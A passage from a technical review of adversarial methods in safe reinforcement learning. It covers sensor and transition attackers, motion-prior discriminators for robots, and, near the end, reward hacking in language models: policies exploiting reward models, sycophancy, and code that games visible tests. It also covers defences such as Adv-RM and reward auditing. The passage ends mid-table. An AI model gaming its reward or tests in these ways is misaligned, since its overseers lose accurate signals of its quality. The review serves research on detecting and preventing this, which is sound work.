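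In theory, a policy that stays within its budget under the max-cost attacker stays within it under every attacker with the same ε. The last two columns show that this doesn't carry over to the experiments. The max-reward attack caused higher costs than the max-cost attack, so the max-cost attacker had not found the worst readings. A likely reason is that its critic evaluates the undisturbed policy. Such a critic estimates the effect of one false reading, not of a sequence of them, as Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues (2024) point out in *Robust off-policy Reinforcement Learning via Soft Constrained Adversary*.

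### Changing how the environment responds

An adversary can also control the transition probabilities, which are the chances of reaching each next state after an action. This is useful when a policy learns in a simulator that may be wrong. The designers start from an estimated model and let the adversary choose any model within some distance of it.

In earlier algorithms, this adversary either minimised the expected reward or maximised the expected cost. Bossens (2023), in *Robust Lagrangian and Adversarial Policy Gradient for Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, argues that it should minimise the whole Lagrangian, which is what the policy maximises. The adversary then steers towards next states where the expected future reward minus λ times the expected future cost is low.

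Suppose an action normally leads to a square with a future reward of 10 and no future cost, and the adversary may redirect a tenth of that probability. It can send the robot to a dead end, with no reward and no cost, or onto forbidden ground, with a reward of 8 and a cost of 1. An adversary that attacks only the reward always chooses the dead end, so the policy gets no practice with forbidden ground. An adversary that attacks only the cost always chooses the forbidden ground, so the policy never learns to avoid dead ends. An adversary that attacks the Lagrangian minimises reward minus λ times cost, which is 0 for the dead end and 8 − λ for the forbidden ground. It therefore chooses the dead end while λ is below 8 and the forbidden ground once λ exceeds 8. When the policy exceeds its cost budget, λ rises and the disturbances shift towards causing violations.

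Bossens also changes how the adversary chooses transitions. The earlier algorithms recompute the worst transitions exactly from the critic's current estimates, so if the critic wrongly rates one state as terrible, the adversary immediately starts sending the robot there from everywhere, then switches targets when the estimate changes. In Adversarial RCPG (robust constrained policy gradient), a neural network produces the transition probabilities instead. It starts as a copy of the estimated model and becomes harsher by small gradient steps, so the policy faces mild disturbances first.

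Bossens tested the algorithms on a 5-by-5 grid where the agent has to reach a goal and may incur at most 3 units of cost from grey squares. The score is the reward minus 500 times any excess cost. When the test varied how reliably the agent's moves succeeded, Adversarial RCPG scored −76.7. Attacking only the reward gave −4,825.8, because the policy far exceeded the cost limit. Attacking only the cost gave −200.0, from a policy that stayed within the limit but never found the goal. Attacking the Lagrangian with exactly recomputed transitions gave −190.5, which was worse than the −133.6 scored by a constrained policy trained without an adversary.

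Adversarial RCPG had the best score on both tests of this task and the second-best on the three other tests. On a second grid, where avoiding cost was harder than finding the goal, attacking only the cost worked best. In an inventory problem, Adversarial RCPG came second with −3,058.6, far behind the recomputed Lagrangian attack's 31.8. These problems are very small, so the results don't settle which adversary to use on a real robot.

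#### An adversary that games its own limit

The adversary is itself a learned policy, and it can game the limit placed on it. For each state and action, the absolute differences between the network's transition probabilities and the estimated ones may sum to at most α. A second multiplier, λ_adv, penalises the adversary for exceeding α.

If the difference is averaged over the states that occur in training episodes, the adversary can lower the average without changing its transitions anywhere, because it controls which states occur. It can steer the agent into states where its transitions already match the estimated model. If they match in 19 steps out of 20 and the difference is 1 in the remaining step, the average is 0.05. That is within a limit of 0.2, although the one unrealistic transition might drop the robot into a pit. The policy would then be training against physics that the designers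 meant to exclude.

Bossens fixes this by computing the gradient of the penalty on a fresh random batch of states and actions at every update. The adversary can't influence this batch, so it can reduce the penalty only by bringing its transitions closer to the model. Before averaging, the algorithm also sets the excess to 0 wherever the difference is below α. This stops faithful transitions in one place from offsetting unrealistic ones elsewhere, much as Peng and colleagues stopped very safe responses from offsetting unsafe ones.

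The multiplier λ_adv still uses the adversary's own episodes, so states the agent often visits count for more. Bossens sees no risk in this because the adversary receives no gradient through that measurement. He also reports that the adversary kept to its limits in the experiments. In principle, though, if the agent happens to visit mostly faithful states, λ_adv could fall too low and weaken the penalty everywhere.

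### Learning to fail first

The adversaries described so far oppose the policy during its training. *Adversarial Behavior Exclusion for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Rahman, Liu and Alqahtani, 2023) presents AdvEx-RL, a method that keeps the adversary out of the task altogether and trains three separate policies.

The first adversary controls the robot itself and earns reward for violating the constraint. It learns, for example, to drive into walls as efficiently as possible. Its critic learns to predict how much cost will follow each action if the adversary stays in control.

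The second is a safety policy, which learns to behave as differently as possible from the adversary, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. An action can differ from the adversary's and still be unsafe, so the objective also favours actions with a low predicted cost. Training starts the safety policy from states that the adversary, the task policy or random actions have reached, so that it practises recovering from dangerous situations.

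The third is an ordinary task policy, trained without the constraint. When the robot is in use, the adversary's critic predicts the cost of every action that the task policy proposes. If the predicted cost is above a threshold, the robot takes the safety policy's action instead. The designers have to find the threshold by testing in each environment.

Because of this separation, one safety policy can protect any task policy in the same environment, but this relies on strong assumptions. The adversary must be optimal and have explored the environment thoroughly, because a weak adversary makes the danger look smaller than it is. Every state must also have at least one safe action. A car too close to a wall to brake in time has none, so the check has to intervene well before that point.

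The check is also pessimistic by design, since it predicts what would happen if an adversary were driving the robot. It may reject a narrow passage that the task policy would drive through without trouble. This can produce a deadlock, in which the task policy repeatedly approaches the passage and the safety policy backs away. Rahman and colleagues argue that a temporary deadlock can be reasonable for an expensive robot that is waiting for help.

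They report an average safety score above 75% when the test environments varied ten times as much as usual, better than seven other methods. The score measures the share of the maximum episode length that passes before a violation, so an average of 75% is possible even if every episode contains a violation.

### Errors that drift, and attackers with less information

Liu and colleagues' attacker chooses each false reading independently of the last one. Real sensor errors often build up gradually, as when a gyroscope slowly loses its calibration. *TCRL* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) studies attacks that build up in this way. The error at step t, p_t, may differ from the previous error, p_{t−1}, by at most a limit that grows with the size of earlier errors, so the reading can drift further from the truth over time.

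Their training method uses a network to estimate the worst-case future cost, rather than an explicit attacker. The estimate assumes that at every step the policy takes the most costly action that any reading within ε could lead it to take. A multiplier keeps this estimate within the budget. Two more constraints limit how strongly successive rewards are correlated and how quickly their distribution changes. These are meant to make the rewards harder for an attacker to predict.

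Xu and colleagues tested a ball-shaped robot and a car on circling and running tasks. Under the drifting attack, the ball trained without disturbances had a cost of 75.4 for circling and 241.5 for running. Training against the max-cost attacker reduced these to 25.3 and 29.3, and the new method reduced them to 3.8 and 1.6. For the car, the new method was only slightly better than max-cost training. Under the max-cost attack, max-cost training had a lower cost than the new method in all four tasks.

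The ball's results are surprising because drifting errors that stay within ε are a special case of independent errors within ε. A policy that could handle the worst independent errors would handle the drifting ones too. The high costs after max-cost training are further evidence that the max-cost attacker doesn't find the worst case.

The drifting attacker was not very good either. It aimed to minimise the reward minus a fraction of the cost. Against policies trained with the new method, it raised the reward in all four tasks, for instance from 760 to 900 for the running car, while adding only 0.2 to the cost. It would have done better on its objective by leaving the readings alone. The low costs in this test therefore don't show that a better attacker would fail.

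All these sensor attackers have access to the policy's networks. Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems*, describe an attack that does not need this access. They infer a constraint from 20 recorded episodes of safe behaviour and use it to choose false readings. This attack caused more violations than random errors in 12 of 15 combinations of task and error size. In 7 it also beat the max-cost and max-reward attacks, which do have access to the networks. The attack also drove a small physical robot off its track in 17 of 19 runs, using errors in the processed camera and motion data. Random errors of the same size never did, but they were tested in only 5 runs.

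They also attacked the robust policies that Liu and colleagues had released, with ε = 0.10. The table gives the average cost per episode.

| Training method | Car, circle | Drone, circle | Drone, run |
|---|---|---|---|
| No disturbances | 96.8 | 43.2 | 65.6 |
| Against the max-cost attacker | 65.1 | 43.2 | 108.2 |
| Penalty for changing actions, with max-cost readings | 0.8 | 9.9 | 0.0 |

Liu and colleagues found the opposite order, with adversarial training clearly safer than the penalty. The bound may explain part of the difference. If the released policies were trained with the same ε as in the published experiments, Fan and colleagues' errors were two to four times larger than any in those policies' training. The attacks also differ, and Fan and colleagues tested only one trained policy for each entry. The penalty also reduced the running drone's undisturbed reward from 1,137 to 553.

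### Choosing the size of the disturbance

When a method limits the adversary's disturbances, its designers usually have to choose the bound. A bound that is too small leaves the policy unprepared for real disturbances, while one that is too large makes it give up reward to guard against events that never happen. In the extreme case, no policy can both do the task and stay within the constraint budget.

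Data can sometimes supply the bound. Bossens sets the limit on the transitions to

α(s, a) = √( (2/n) · ln(2^S · S · A / δ) ),

where n is how often the data contain action a in state s, S and A are the numbers of states and actions, and 1 − δ is the desired confidence. The true environment then lies within the limits with probability at least 1 − δ. For 25 states, 4 actions and 90% confidence, α is about √(48.5/n). Two probability distributions can never differ by more than 2 on this measure, so with 12 observations or fewer the limit excludes nothing. Bringing α down to 0.2 takes about 1,200 observations of every action in every state, which is realistic for a small grid but not for a robot with cameras.

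Engineers often know roughly how sensor noise is distributed, and Nakanishi and colleagues use this knowledge in place of a hard bound on the error. A hard bound lets the attacker choose freely among the errors within it and rules out all others, but real noise usually has no such cutoff. Their attacker can choose any error that the noise could produce but is penalised for departing from the noise distribution. With a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the best attack multiplies the natural probability of each error by e^(−Q/κ), where Q is the policy's expected return after that error and κ is the weight on the penalty.

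For example, suppose a sensor is right 99% of the time, with an expected return of 10, and badly wrong 1% of the time, with a return of 0. If κ is 5, the attacker causes the error about 7% of the time. If κ is 2, it does so about 60% of the time. The designers still have to choose κ, but they are now choosing how much more often than normal the policy should face bad luck.

Nakanishi and colleagues illustrate the effect with two bridges over a deep valley, one short and narrow and the other longer but wide. A traveller can take the narrow bridge when the view is clear but should take the wide one in fog. An attacker that models the fog realistically makes the policy choose the wide bridge only when the fog is thick enough to justify the detour. Their attacker targets reward rather than a separate safety cost, but the same construction could target the Lagrangian.

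Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, address a related setting, the weight on a penalty for sensitivity to false readings. They replace the usual fixed weight with a Lagrange multiplier that adjusts to keep the estimated worst-case reward above a target, so designers can specify how much performance they want under attack. The method still assumes a given ε, and it constrains only reward, so it doesn't by itself limit collisions or any other safety cost.

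Formal bounds help only a little with the choice. Liu and colleagues prove that the cost under attack can't exceed a limit that depends on ε and on L, which measures how quickly the policy's action probabilities change with its readings. The result correctly shows that smaller errors and a smoother policy help, but the limit can be too high to rule anything out. With a discount factor of 0.99, ε = 0.05 and L = 1, the limit for a whole episode is more than 20,000 times the largest possible cost of a single step, while the total discounted cost can never be more than 100 times that amount.

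A simple safety margin can work well. Fan and colleagues attacked running cars that had trained with a different constrained algorithm and no adversary, and that happened to drive more slowly. These cars earned 7% to 15% less reward than the standard one, but had no violations for ε up to 0.10. At ε = 0.20 their cost was between 29 and 68, compared with 257 for the standard car. Designers could create such a margin on purpose by training with a stricter speed limit than the real one, but only when they know which quantity needs the margin, and driving slowly does not help a car whose position reading is wrong.

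The same restriction applies to the adversaries. Training against false sensor readings gives no guarantee about altered transitions, such as those caused by a slippery floor, or vice versa.

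## Discriminators that replace hand-written penalties

Adversarial imitation uses a discriminator to enforce behaviour that is easier to record (as "reference data") than to describe in rules, such as a natural gait.

*AMP* (Peng, Ma and colleagues, 2021) introduced Adversarial Motion Priors for animated characters, and roboticists soon adopted the method. An earlier method, generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), compared states and actions. Recordings of people and animals show poses but not the motor commands behind them, so AMP compares transitions, or pairs of successive states (s, s′).

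### The loss, the reward and a round of training

The discriminator D gives every transition a score, ideally 1 for reference transitions and −1 for the policy's. Its training minimises

mean over reference data of (D − 1)² + mean over policy data of (D + 1)² + (w/2) · mean over reference data of ‖∇D‖².

The first two terms are least-squares losses. Peng, Ma and colleagues preferred them to the usual classification loss, whose gradients vanish once the discriminator is confident. The third term is a gradient penalty, where ∇D measures how quickly the score changes with the discriminator's inputs and w is 10. An imperfect discriminator's score can have a slope even at real reference movements, and a policy that follows the slope overshoots them and has to come back. The penalty flattens the score at those movements. When Peng, Ma and colleagues removed it, performance fluctuated widely during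 training and the final movements had visible flaws.

The policy's style reward is

r_S = max(0, 1 − ¼(D − 1)²),

so a score of 1 earns 1, a score of 0 earns 0.75 and a score of −1 earns nothing. The total reward is a weighted sum of r_S and an ordinary task reward, such as one for moving at the right speed.

A short calculation shows what this formula pays for. Suppose a transition has frequency p in the reference data and q in the policy's behaviour. Without the gradient penalty, the score that minimises the loss is (p − q)/(p + q), and the style reward becomes

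1 − (q/(p + q))².

A movement receives a reward of 0.75 if it is equally common in the reference data and the policy's behaviour, and 0.19 if the policy makes it nine times as often as the reference. A movement that never occurs in the reference data receives 0, whether it is dangerous or just new.

A round of training begins with a batch of episodes that start from poses picked at random from the recordings. Most end early if any part of the body except the feet touches the ground. At every step, the program adds the task reward to a style reward computed from the discriminator's score for the transition. It stores the episodes in a buffer with those from earlier rounds. The discriminator then takes several gradient steps, each on a random batch of reference transitions and an equally large batch from the buffer. The older episodes keep it from fitting only the latest policy. Finally, the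 program updates the policy using the new episodes.

### A few seconds of dog motion against 13 terms

Escontrela, Peng and colleagues (2022) compared this method directly with reward shaping in *Adversarial Motion Priors Make Good Substitutes for Complex Reward Functions*. They trained three policies for a simulated four-legged robot to follow speed commands. The first policy's style reward came from a discriminator trained on 4.5 seconds of recordings of a German Shepherd. The second used an existing hand-designed reward with 13 style terms, such as penalties on torque, collisions and large contact forces, with weights from 0.00000025 to 10. The third had no style reward.

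They measured the robot's speed and its cost of transport, which is the energy it uses per unit of weight and distance.

| Commanded speed (m/s) | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed, discriminator | 0.36 | 0.77 | 1.11 | 1.52 |
| Speed, 13 terms | 0.41 | 0.88 | 1.28 | 1.67 |
| Speed, no style reward | 0.42 | 0.82 | 1.22 | 1.61 |
| Cost of transport, discriminator | 1.07 | 0.93 | 1.02 | 1.12 |
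| Cost of transport, 13 terms | 1.54 | 1.37 | 1.40 | 1.41 |
| Cost of transport, no style reward | 14.03 | 8.00 | 6.05 | 5.18 |

The policy with no style reward was the most accurate at three of the four speeds. It moved by vibrating its feet against the ground, which worked only because the simulator's physics were inaccurate there. Escontrela and colleagues judged this motion too violent to try on a real robot.

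The policy trained with the discriminator used 21% to 32% less energy than the one trained with the 13-term hand-designed reward. It ran slightly slow, by 0.03 to 0.09 m/s, while the other ran slightly fast, by 0.01 to 0.08 m/s. Escontrela and colleagues attribute the energy savings to the efficient gaits of dogs and to the policy's ability to switch between them. On the real robot, the policy changed from a pace to a canter when the commanded speed rose from 1 to 2 m/s.

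This is good evidence that a short recording can replace a lot of tuning, but the comparison used only one hand-designed reward, and a version tuned for energy might have performed as well. The measurements covered speed and energy but not collisions or joint limits, which several of the 13 terms were meant to control.

The style reward also has a fixed weight, 0.65 against 0.35 for the task. Designers choose one weight instead of 13, which avoids the kind of grid search that failed for Roy and colleagues, but they still can't set a limit on how unnatural the movement may be. The policy will move unnaturally whenever doing so gains more task reward than it loses in style reward.

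### Inferring the rule behind the demonstrations

*Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2021) uses demonstrations to learn a cost, which it enforces with a Lagrange multiplier. The designers supply the task reward, so the algorithm can detect where a demonstrator gave up reward. In the paper's illustration, two bridges lead to a goal, and a lion sits on the shorter route. The demonstrator takes the longer route, and the algorithm infers that the shorter one is off limits, although it has no information about the lion.

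A network ζ(s, a) produces a number between 0 and 1, with values near 1 for allowed actions. The cost is 1 − ζ, and its budget is very small. The algorithm first trains a policy to earn as much reward as it can under the current cost. It then changes the network in the direction

mean over demonstrations of ∇log ζ − mean over the policy's episodes of ∇log ζ.

This raises ζ where the demonstrator goes and lowers it where the policy goes. The two effects cancel where both go equally often, so ζ falls mainly in places the policy visits but the demonstrator avoids. The formula comes from maximising the probability of the demonstrations, assuming that demonstrators choose among allowed routes with a probability that grows exponentially with the reward. An extra term pulls ζ towards 1, so that the network forbids as little as possible.

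In one test, an agent was meant to drive laps around a track and earned 3 points each time it drove onto a golden tile. Without a constraint, it moved back and forth on a single tile. With the inferred constraint, it performed as well as the demonstrator. Two simulated robots that were not allowed to go too far backwards also matched the demonstrator.

A GAIL-style discriminator, which Anwar and colleagues added to the known task reward, did equally well in all these tests. It did worse when they transferred the constraints learned on a four-legged "ant" to an ant with two disabled legs and to a simple point robot with a different task. With the inferred constraint, both new agents matched an expert. With the discriminator, they never broke the rule, but the discriminator ruled out so much harmless behaviour that they earned less than agents trained without any constraint, even though the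 test ended an episode at the first violation.

The inferred constraint has limits too. The derivation assumes an environment without randomness, the method handles only absolute prohibitions, and the true rule in the robot tests was a single line that the robot must not cross. Training lowers ζ only where the policy goes. If the original task gives the policy no reason to approach a cliff, the network never learns that the cliff is off limits, and an agent with a different task may go straight there.

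### Unfamiliar movements and harmful ones

AMP has the same difficulty with harmless behaviour, since its reward treats all movements outside the reference data alike. Peng, Ma and colleagues measured the effect on a simulated humanoid that had to move at speeds from 1 to 5 m/s. It earned 0.90 of the maximum task return when the reference data included walking, jogging and running. With only running data it earned 0.63, and with only walking data it earned 0.46 because it never learned to run. *Multi-Gait Learning for Humanoid Robots Using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same problem for real humanoids, where the discriminator discourages the extreme movements needed for speed or jump height. The paper proposes using the discriminator only for gaits where the recordings closely match the wanted movement.

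New sequences of familiar movements cause less trouble, because the discriminator receives only a short piece of motion at a time. Peng, Ma and colleagues trained a character on recordings that showed either walking or punching, never both, and it learned to walk up to a target and punch it. However, the discriminator does little to prevent collisions. Its inputs describe the character's speed, its joints and the positions of its hands and feet relative to its body, but not its surroundings, so a robot that walks into a person with a perfect gait loses no style reward before the impact.

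The choice of discriminator inputs affects even the movement itself. When Peng, Ma and colleagues left out joint velocities, a character that should have learned to roll tended to hold a fixed pose on the ground instead. *Learning Bipedal Walking on a Quadruped Robot via Adversarial Motion Priors* (Peng, Bao and colleagues, 2024) trained a simulated four-legged robot to walk on its hind legs, using a discriminator whose inputs did not include contact forces. The robot's two hind feet pressed on the ground with unequal force.

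In *ADP*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this systematically by varying what the discriminator could observe. They trained a simulated humanoid to keep walking after a sudden push that changed its speed by 3 m/s. The discriminator's reference data came from computed walking trajectories rather than recordings of people.

| Training signal added to the task reward | Falls avoided |
|---|---|
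| None | 5.5% |
| Hand-written match to reference forces, momentum and foot contacts | 14.1% |
| Discriminator, joint positions and movements | 73.4% |
| Discriminator, forces, momentum and foot contacts | 91.4% |
| The same without contact forces | 82.0% |
| The same without momentum | 45.3% |
| The same without foot contacts | 30.5% |

The second and fourth rows also compare the discriminator with reward shaping, since they use the same features and reference data. Hand-written rewards for staying close to the average of each reference movement barely helped. The discriminator worked far better, but only with the right inputs. A push changes momentum and contact forces almost at once but affects the joints more slowly, so a discriminator given only joint data responds late.

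These results depend heavily on tuning. The best discriminator took 8 time steps as input. With 4 steps the success rate was 49.2% and with 16 it was 33.6%, both worse than the discriminator that used only joints. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that recordings of people might also have helped the joint-only discriminator, and that their own does nothing to keep the joints moving naturally.

### Collapse onto one style

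When the reference data contain several styles, a policy may learn only one. Peng, Ma and colleagues reported that policies trained on large datasets tended to imitate a small subset of the recordings. Vollenweider, Bjelonic and colleagues observed in *Advanced Skills through Multiple Adversarial Motion Priors in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) that if two recorded styles suit the same task, the policy may pick the easier one or mix the two. If the task reward doesn't favour any particular behaviour, the policy may just oscillate between two states.

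In theory, the reward discourages this collapse. Suppose half the reference data show walking and half show trotting, and the policy only trots. Each trotting movement is then twice as common in the policy's behaviour as in the data, so it earns 1 − (2/3)² = 0.56, while a walking movement would earn nearly 1. But the clumsy movements between a trot and a walk earn less than either, so a policy that improves in small steps can get stuck trotting.

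Vollenweider and colleagues gave each style its own discriminator and told the policy which style to use. A single policy learned to walk on four legs, duck under a table and stand up on its hind legs. It performed each skill about as well as a specialised policy, although it took about 300 more training rounds to learn to stand up.

Vollenweider and colleagues also used a reference movement to solve a problem that hand-written rewards had left. Under a policy trained with task rewards alone, their robot sat down from its hind legs by falling forward onto its front legs, with impacts that exceeded the safety limit for the knees. They recorded the robot standing up, reversed the recording and used it as the reference for sitting down. The robot then squatted before tipping forward, which softened the landing.

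Separate discriminators have since become a common remedy. *Towards Adaptive Humanoid Control via Multi-Behavior Distillation and Reinforced Fine-Tuning* (2025) uses one for walking and one for getting up after a fall. *Unified Walking, Running, and Recovery for Humanoids via State-Dependent Adversarial Motion Priors* (2026) does much the same, but its walking discriminator also receives the commanded speed, so a single network can cover the range from walking to running. Peng, Bao and colleagues avoided the problem by keeping only one gait in the data. All these remedies require someone to sort the recordings by skill, which AMP was originally designed to avoid. A survey by Li, Hutter and Krause, *Feature-Based vs. GAN-Based Learning from Demonstrations* (2025), describes other methods that learn a numerical code for each style without labels.

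### A discriminator that is too strong

A discriminator can also learn too quickly. Early in training, a robot's movements look nothing like the reference data, and the discriminator may score all of them at −1. The style reward is then 0 for every movement, so a slightly better stride gets no more style reward than a fall. Li and colleagues call this discriminator saturation and consider it especially serious on rough terrain, where the policy most needs guidance.

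The least-squares loss and the gradient penalty reduce this risk but do not remove it. Another remedy is to train the discriminator to estimate a Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the policy's movements as a whole are from the reference movements. This distance shrinks as the policy improves, even while the two sets of movements are still easy to tell apart. *APEX* (2025), which trains legged robots, still describes adversarial instability as a fundamental limitation and returns to directly rewarding the policy for following a reference movement.

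Direct tracking was already more precise than AMP in 2021, when Peng, Ma and colleagues compared the two on 20 single recordings and tracking came closer to the recorded poses in 18. Tracking also avoids saturation, because its reward is a fixed formula. But the robot has to follow a particular movement at a particular time, which makes it harder to depart from the recording when the task requires it. Li and colleagues think newer tracking methods partly overcome this with learned representations of movement, and they recommend choosing between the two approaches according to the task.

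### Hand-written terms alongside the discriminator

Adversarial Motion Priors are still used, for example in *DAMP* (2026), which adjusts the balance between a humanoid's task and style rewards during training. But the hand-written terms that the 2022 experiment left out have largely returned. *Unified Walking, Running, and Recovery* combines its two discriminators with rewards for smoothness and posture and penalties for energy use and falls. Peng, Bao and colleagues add a separate reward for safe, smooth movement. *Learning to Walk in Costume* (2025), about a humanoid whose costume restricts its movement, keeps several groups of hand-designed rewards and reports that each proved critical when tested.

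The claim that a few seconds of motion can substitute for a complex reward has held up best for gait. Recordings show how a healthy animal moves, but not how much torque a particular motor can take or how hard a robot may hit the ground. These limits are easy to measure, so designers can write them as costs with budgets, use a multiplier to set the penalty, and use the discriminator only for style.

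## Reward models, the policies that fool them, and adversarial repair

Developers of language models can't measure whether an answer is honest or would help someone commit a crime the way an engineer can measure the torque on a motor, so they rely on judgements. People, or sometimes other models, compare two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. A reward model learns to predict these choices, and its score becomes the policy's reward.

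The usual method assumes that a judge prefers response y₁ to response y₂ with probability

σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

and r is the reward model's score. Training adjusts r to make the recorded choices as likely as possible. A lead of 1 point gives a response a 73% chance of winning the comparison, and a lead of 3 points gives it 95%.

If the judges reliably prefer a refusal to working instructions for making a poison, the reward model gives such instructions a low score and the policy learns to refuse, although nobody wrote a penalty. But the same score also covers clarity, tone and everything else the judges cared about, so a response that breaks the rule against such instructions can in principle make up the lost points on those other qualities.

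A reward model is a learned critic, like the discriminators used for gait, but developers usually freeze it before the policy starts to train, so it doesn't learn from the responses the policy discovers later. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) describes the policy in this situation as an adversary that exploits the reward model's weaknesses.

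### How optimisation finds the mistakes

Training usually penalises the policy for diverging from the original model, with the penalty weighted by β. The best policy under this penalty gives each response its original probability multiplied by e^(r/β), where r is the reward model's score, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. A rare response with a mistakenly high score can therefore become common.

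Suppose 99.9% of the original model's responses are ordinary answers that score 1, and 0.1% contain an odd phrase that the reward model wrongly scores at 5. With β = 1, the best policy uses the odd phrase in 5% of its responses. With β = 0.5, it uses the phrase in 75% of them, which raises the average score from 1.2 to 4.0 even if responses with the phrase are actually worthless.

Reward models are most likely to make mistakes like this on unusual responses. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, point out that the annotated examples cover only part of what a language model can write, and that reward models often give high scores to poor responses that are unlike those examples.

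The typical sign that a policy is exploiting its reward model is a score that keeps rising while an independent measure of quality stalls or falls. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) studied this using a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges. As the policy moved away from the original model, its gold score first rose with the square root of the divergence and later fell, while its score from the training reward model kept rising. The shape of the gold curve changed smoothly with the size of the training reward model, which made it possible to predict the peak gold score.

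Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, found the same pattern in a recent model with 35 billion parameters. They trained it for 200 steps on two tasks, counselling patients and writing stories, and measured quality with outside benchmarks. The reward model's score rose throughout. The counselling benchmark peaked at 3.69 and ended at 3.37, and the writing benchmark peaked at 58.9 and ended at 54.8. By the end, about 60% of the counselling replies began with "Okay", up from almost none at the start, and nearly every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. The benchmarks are imperfect measures too, but the policy had not trained on them.

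### Adv-RM: searching for overrated answers

Developers can look for a reward model's mistakes before the policy finds them. In Adv-RM, the method of Bukharin and colleagues, an adversarial policy does the searching. It starts as an ordinary language model and trains against two reward models, a target r₁ and a second model r₂, with both scores rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If r₁ is above the original model's average for the prompt, the adversary earns

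r₁ − λr₂.

Otherwise the adversary earns r₁ minus a constant large enough that this reward is always the lower of the two. It therefore has to write something that the target scores above average and the second model scores poorly.

The weight λ is above 1 so that the adversary prioritises a low score from the second model. Suppose the target gives response A a score of 4 and response B a score of 1, while the second model gives them 0.5 and −2. With λ = 1, the adversary's reward is 3.5 for A and 3 for B, so it favours A, even though both models score A above average. With λ = 10, the rewards are −1 and 21, so it favours B. In an ablation, weighting the two models equally cut the attack's success rate from 93% to 16% of training prompts. An attack counted as successful there only if the target scored the response above average and a gold model placed it in about the bottom 5%.

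No human labels the results. The program keeps a response if the target scores it above average and the adversary's quantity r₁ − λr₂ is at least 1.96 standard deviations above its mean for the original model's responses. This rule assumes that strong disagreement between the reward models indicates poor quality. Bukharin and colleagues checked that assumption against a gold model. Disagreement had almost no correlation with quality among ordinary responses (−0.05), but the correlation was −0.70 among the adversary's responses. Disagreement is therefore informative when it is large, but penalising it throughout policy training, as some other methods do, may mostly add noise.

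Each response that passes the filter becomes the rejected response in a new preference pair, and one of the original model's better responses becomes the preferred one. The developers add about 1,000 such pairs to the data, train a new reward model from scratch and attack it. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked.

#### What the attacks found and what the repair achieved

Bukharin and colleagues attacked three leading reward models, with 27, 70 and 340 billion parameters. In 100%, 83% and 79% of the cases examined, respectively, human judges agreed that the adversary's response was worse than the one it had outscored. For an ordinary policy trained for three times its optimal duration, the figures were 20%, 24% and 18%. One model rewarded responses that simply repeated the prompt, another did not penalise gibberish in the middle of a long text, and the largest gave high scores to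 text without punctuation.

The main benefit of the repaired reward models was that later policies kept improving for two to three times as many steps as with ordinary reward models. The best quality they reached in the gold-model experiments was only slightly higher. The baselines included ensembles, which average the scores of several reward models or subtract a penalty for disagreement. Adv-RM matched or beat every baseline with the gold model, and its training was the most stable with real preference data. The improvement would have been hard to predict from a standard test of reward models, where the repaired one scored 84.0% and the ordinary one 83.3%. The procedure took about three times as much computing time as ordinary training.

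Adv-RM can't find a mistake that both reward models make. In the gold-model experiments, the two models had learned from the same data in a different order. If that data favours flattery, both models will reward it, and the adversary gains nothing by flattering. Adding many more than 1,000 adversarial pairs also made the final policy worse, which Bukharin and colleagues attribute to a lack of variety among the examples the adversary found.

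### Adversarial Reward Auditing: reading the critic's internals

*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) looks inside the reward model for signs of a mistake instead of comparing it with another reward model. "Reward hacking" here means gaming the reward model.

In the first stage, the reward model stays frozen while two networks compete. The Hacker is a language model whose reward is the reward model's score, reduced when the Auditor flags a likely exploit. A penalty for drifting from the original model keeps the Hacker's text plausible. The Auditor is a small network that takes as input the activations of the reward model's last internal layer, from which the reward model calculates its score. Its output, A, estimates the probability that the response is genuinely good.

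The Auditor needs examples of both kinds. Preferred responses from the original dataset serve as the good ones, after a check against measures specific to the task. The Hacker's responses are harder to label, because some of them deserve their high scores. The program ranks them by

(1 − C) · G.

G measures how far the Hacker's response outscores the preferred one, as a multiple of the gap between the preferred and rejected responses. C is 1 if the activations for the Hacker's response differ from those for the rejected one in the same direction as the activations for the preferred one do, and 0 if the two directions are unrelated. If the rejected, preferred and Hacker's responses score 1, 2 and 4, G is 2. When C is 0.9, the product G(1 − C) is 0.2, and the response may just be very good. When C is 0.1, the product is 1.8, and the program treats the response as an exploit.

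After a warm-up, the Auditor updates only while the Hacker is fooling it, which keeps it from getting too far ahead of the Hacker. The Auditor also trains on stored examples of earlier exploits that it still fails to detect.

In the second stage, an ordinary policy trains with the reward

r · A^γ,

where γ is 2 or 3 and the Auditor is now frozen. On test responses with equally high scores, A averaged 0.89 for genuine ones and 0.21 for exploits. Squaring these averages gives 0.79 and 0.04, so a typical exploit loses nearly all its reward. The formula needs scores that are never negative, since multiplying a negative score by a small number would raise it.

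*From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) finds that a multiplicative discount works better on coding tasks than subtracting a fixed penalty, because it reduces reward most for the hacked responses that scored highest.

#### Results on three kinds of hacking

Beigi and colleagues tested the method on sycophancy (giving up a correct answer when the user disagrees), overlong summaries, and code that games its visible tests instead of solving the problem. The table shows their results for an 8-billion-parameter model. The last column is the share of problems the code solved, as judged by held-out tests.

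| Training method | Sycophancy | Helpfulness | Summary length (tokens) | Test gaming | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 34.1% | 44.8 | 142 | 3.8% | 31.6% |
| Reward model alone | 67.6% | 79.2 | 341 | 56.9% | 37.1% |
| With a stronger focus on limiting drift | 53.8% | 70.1 | 261 | 43.7% | 34.8% |
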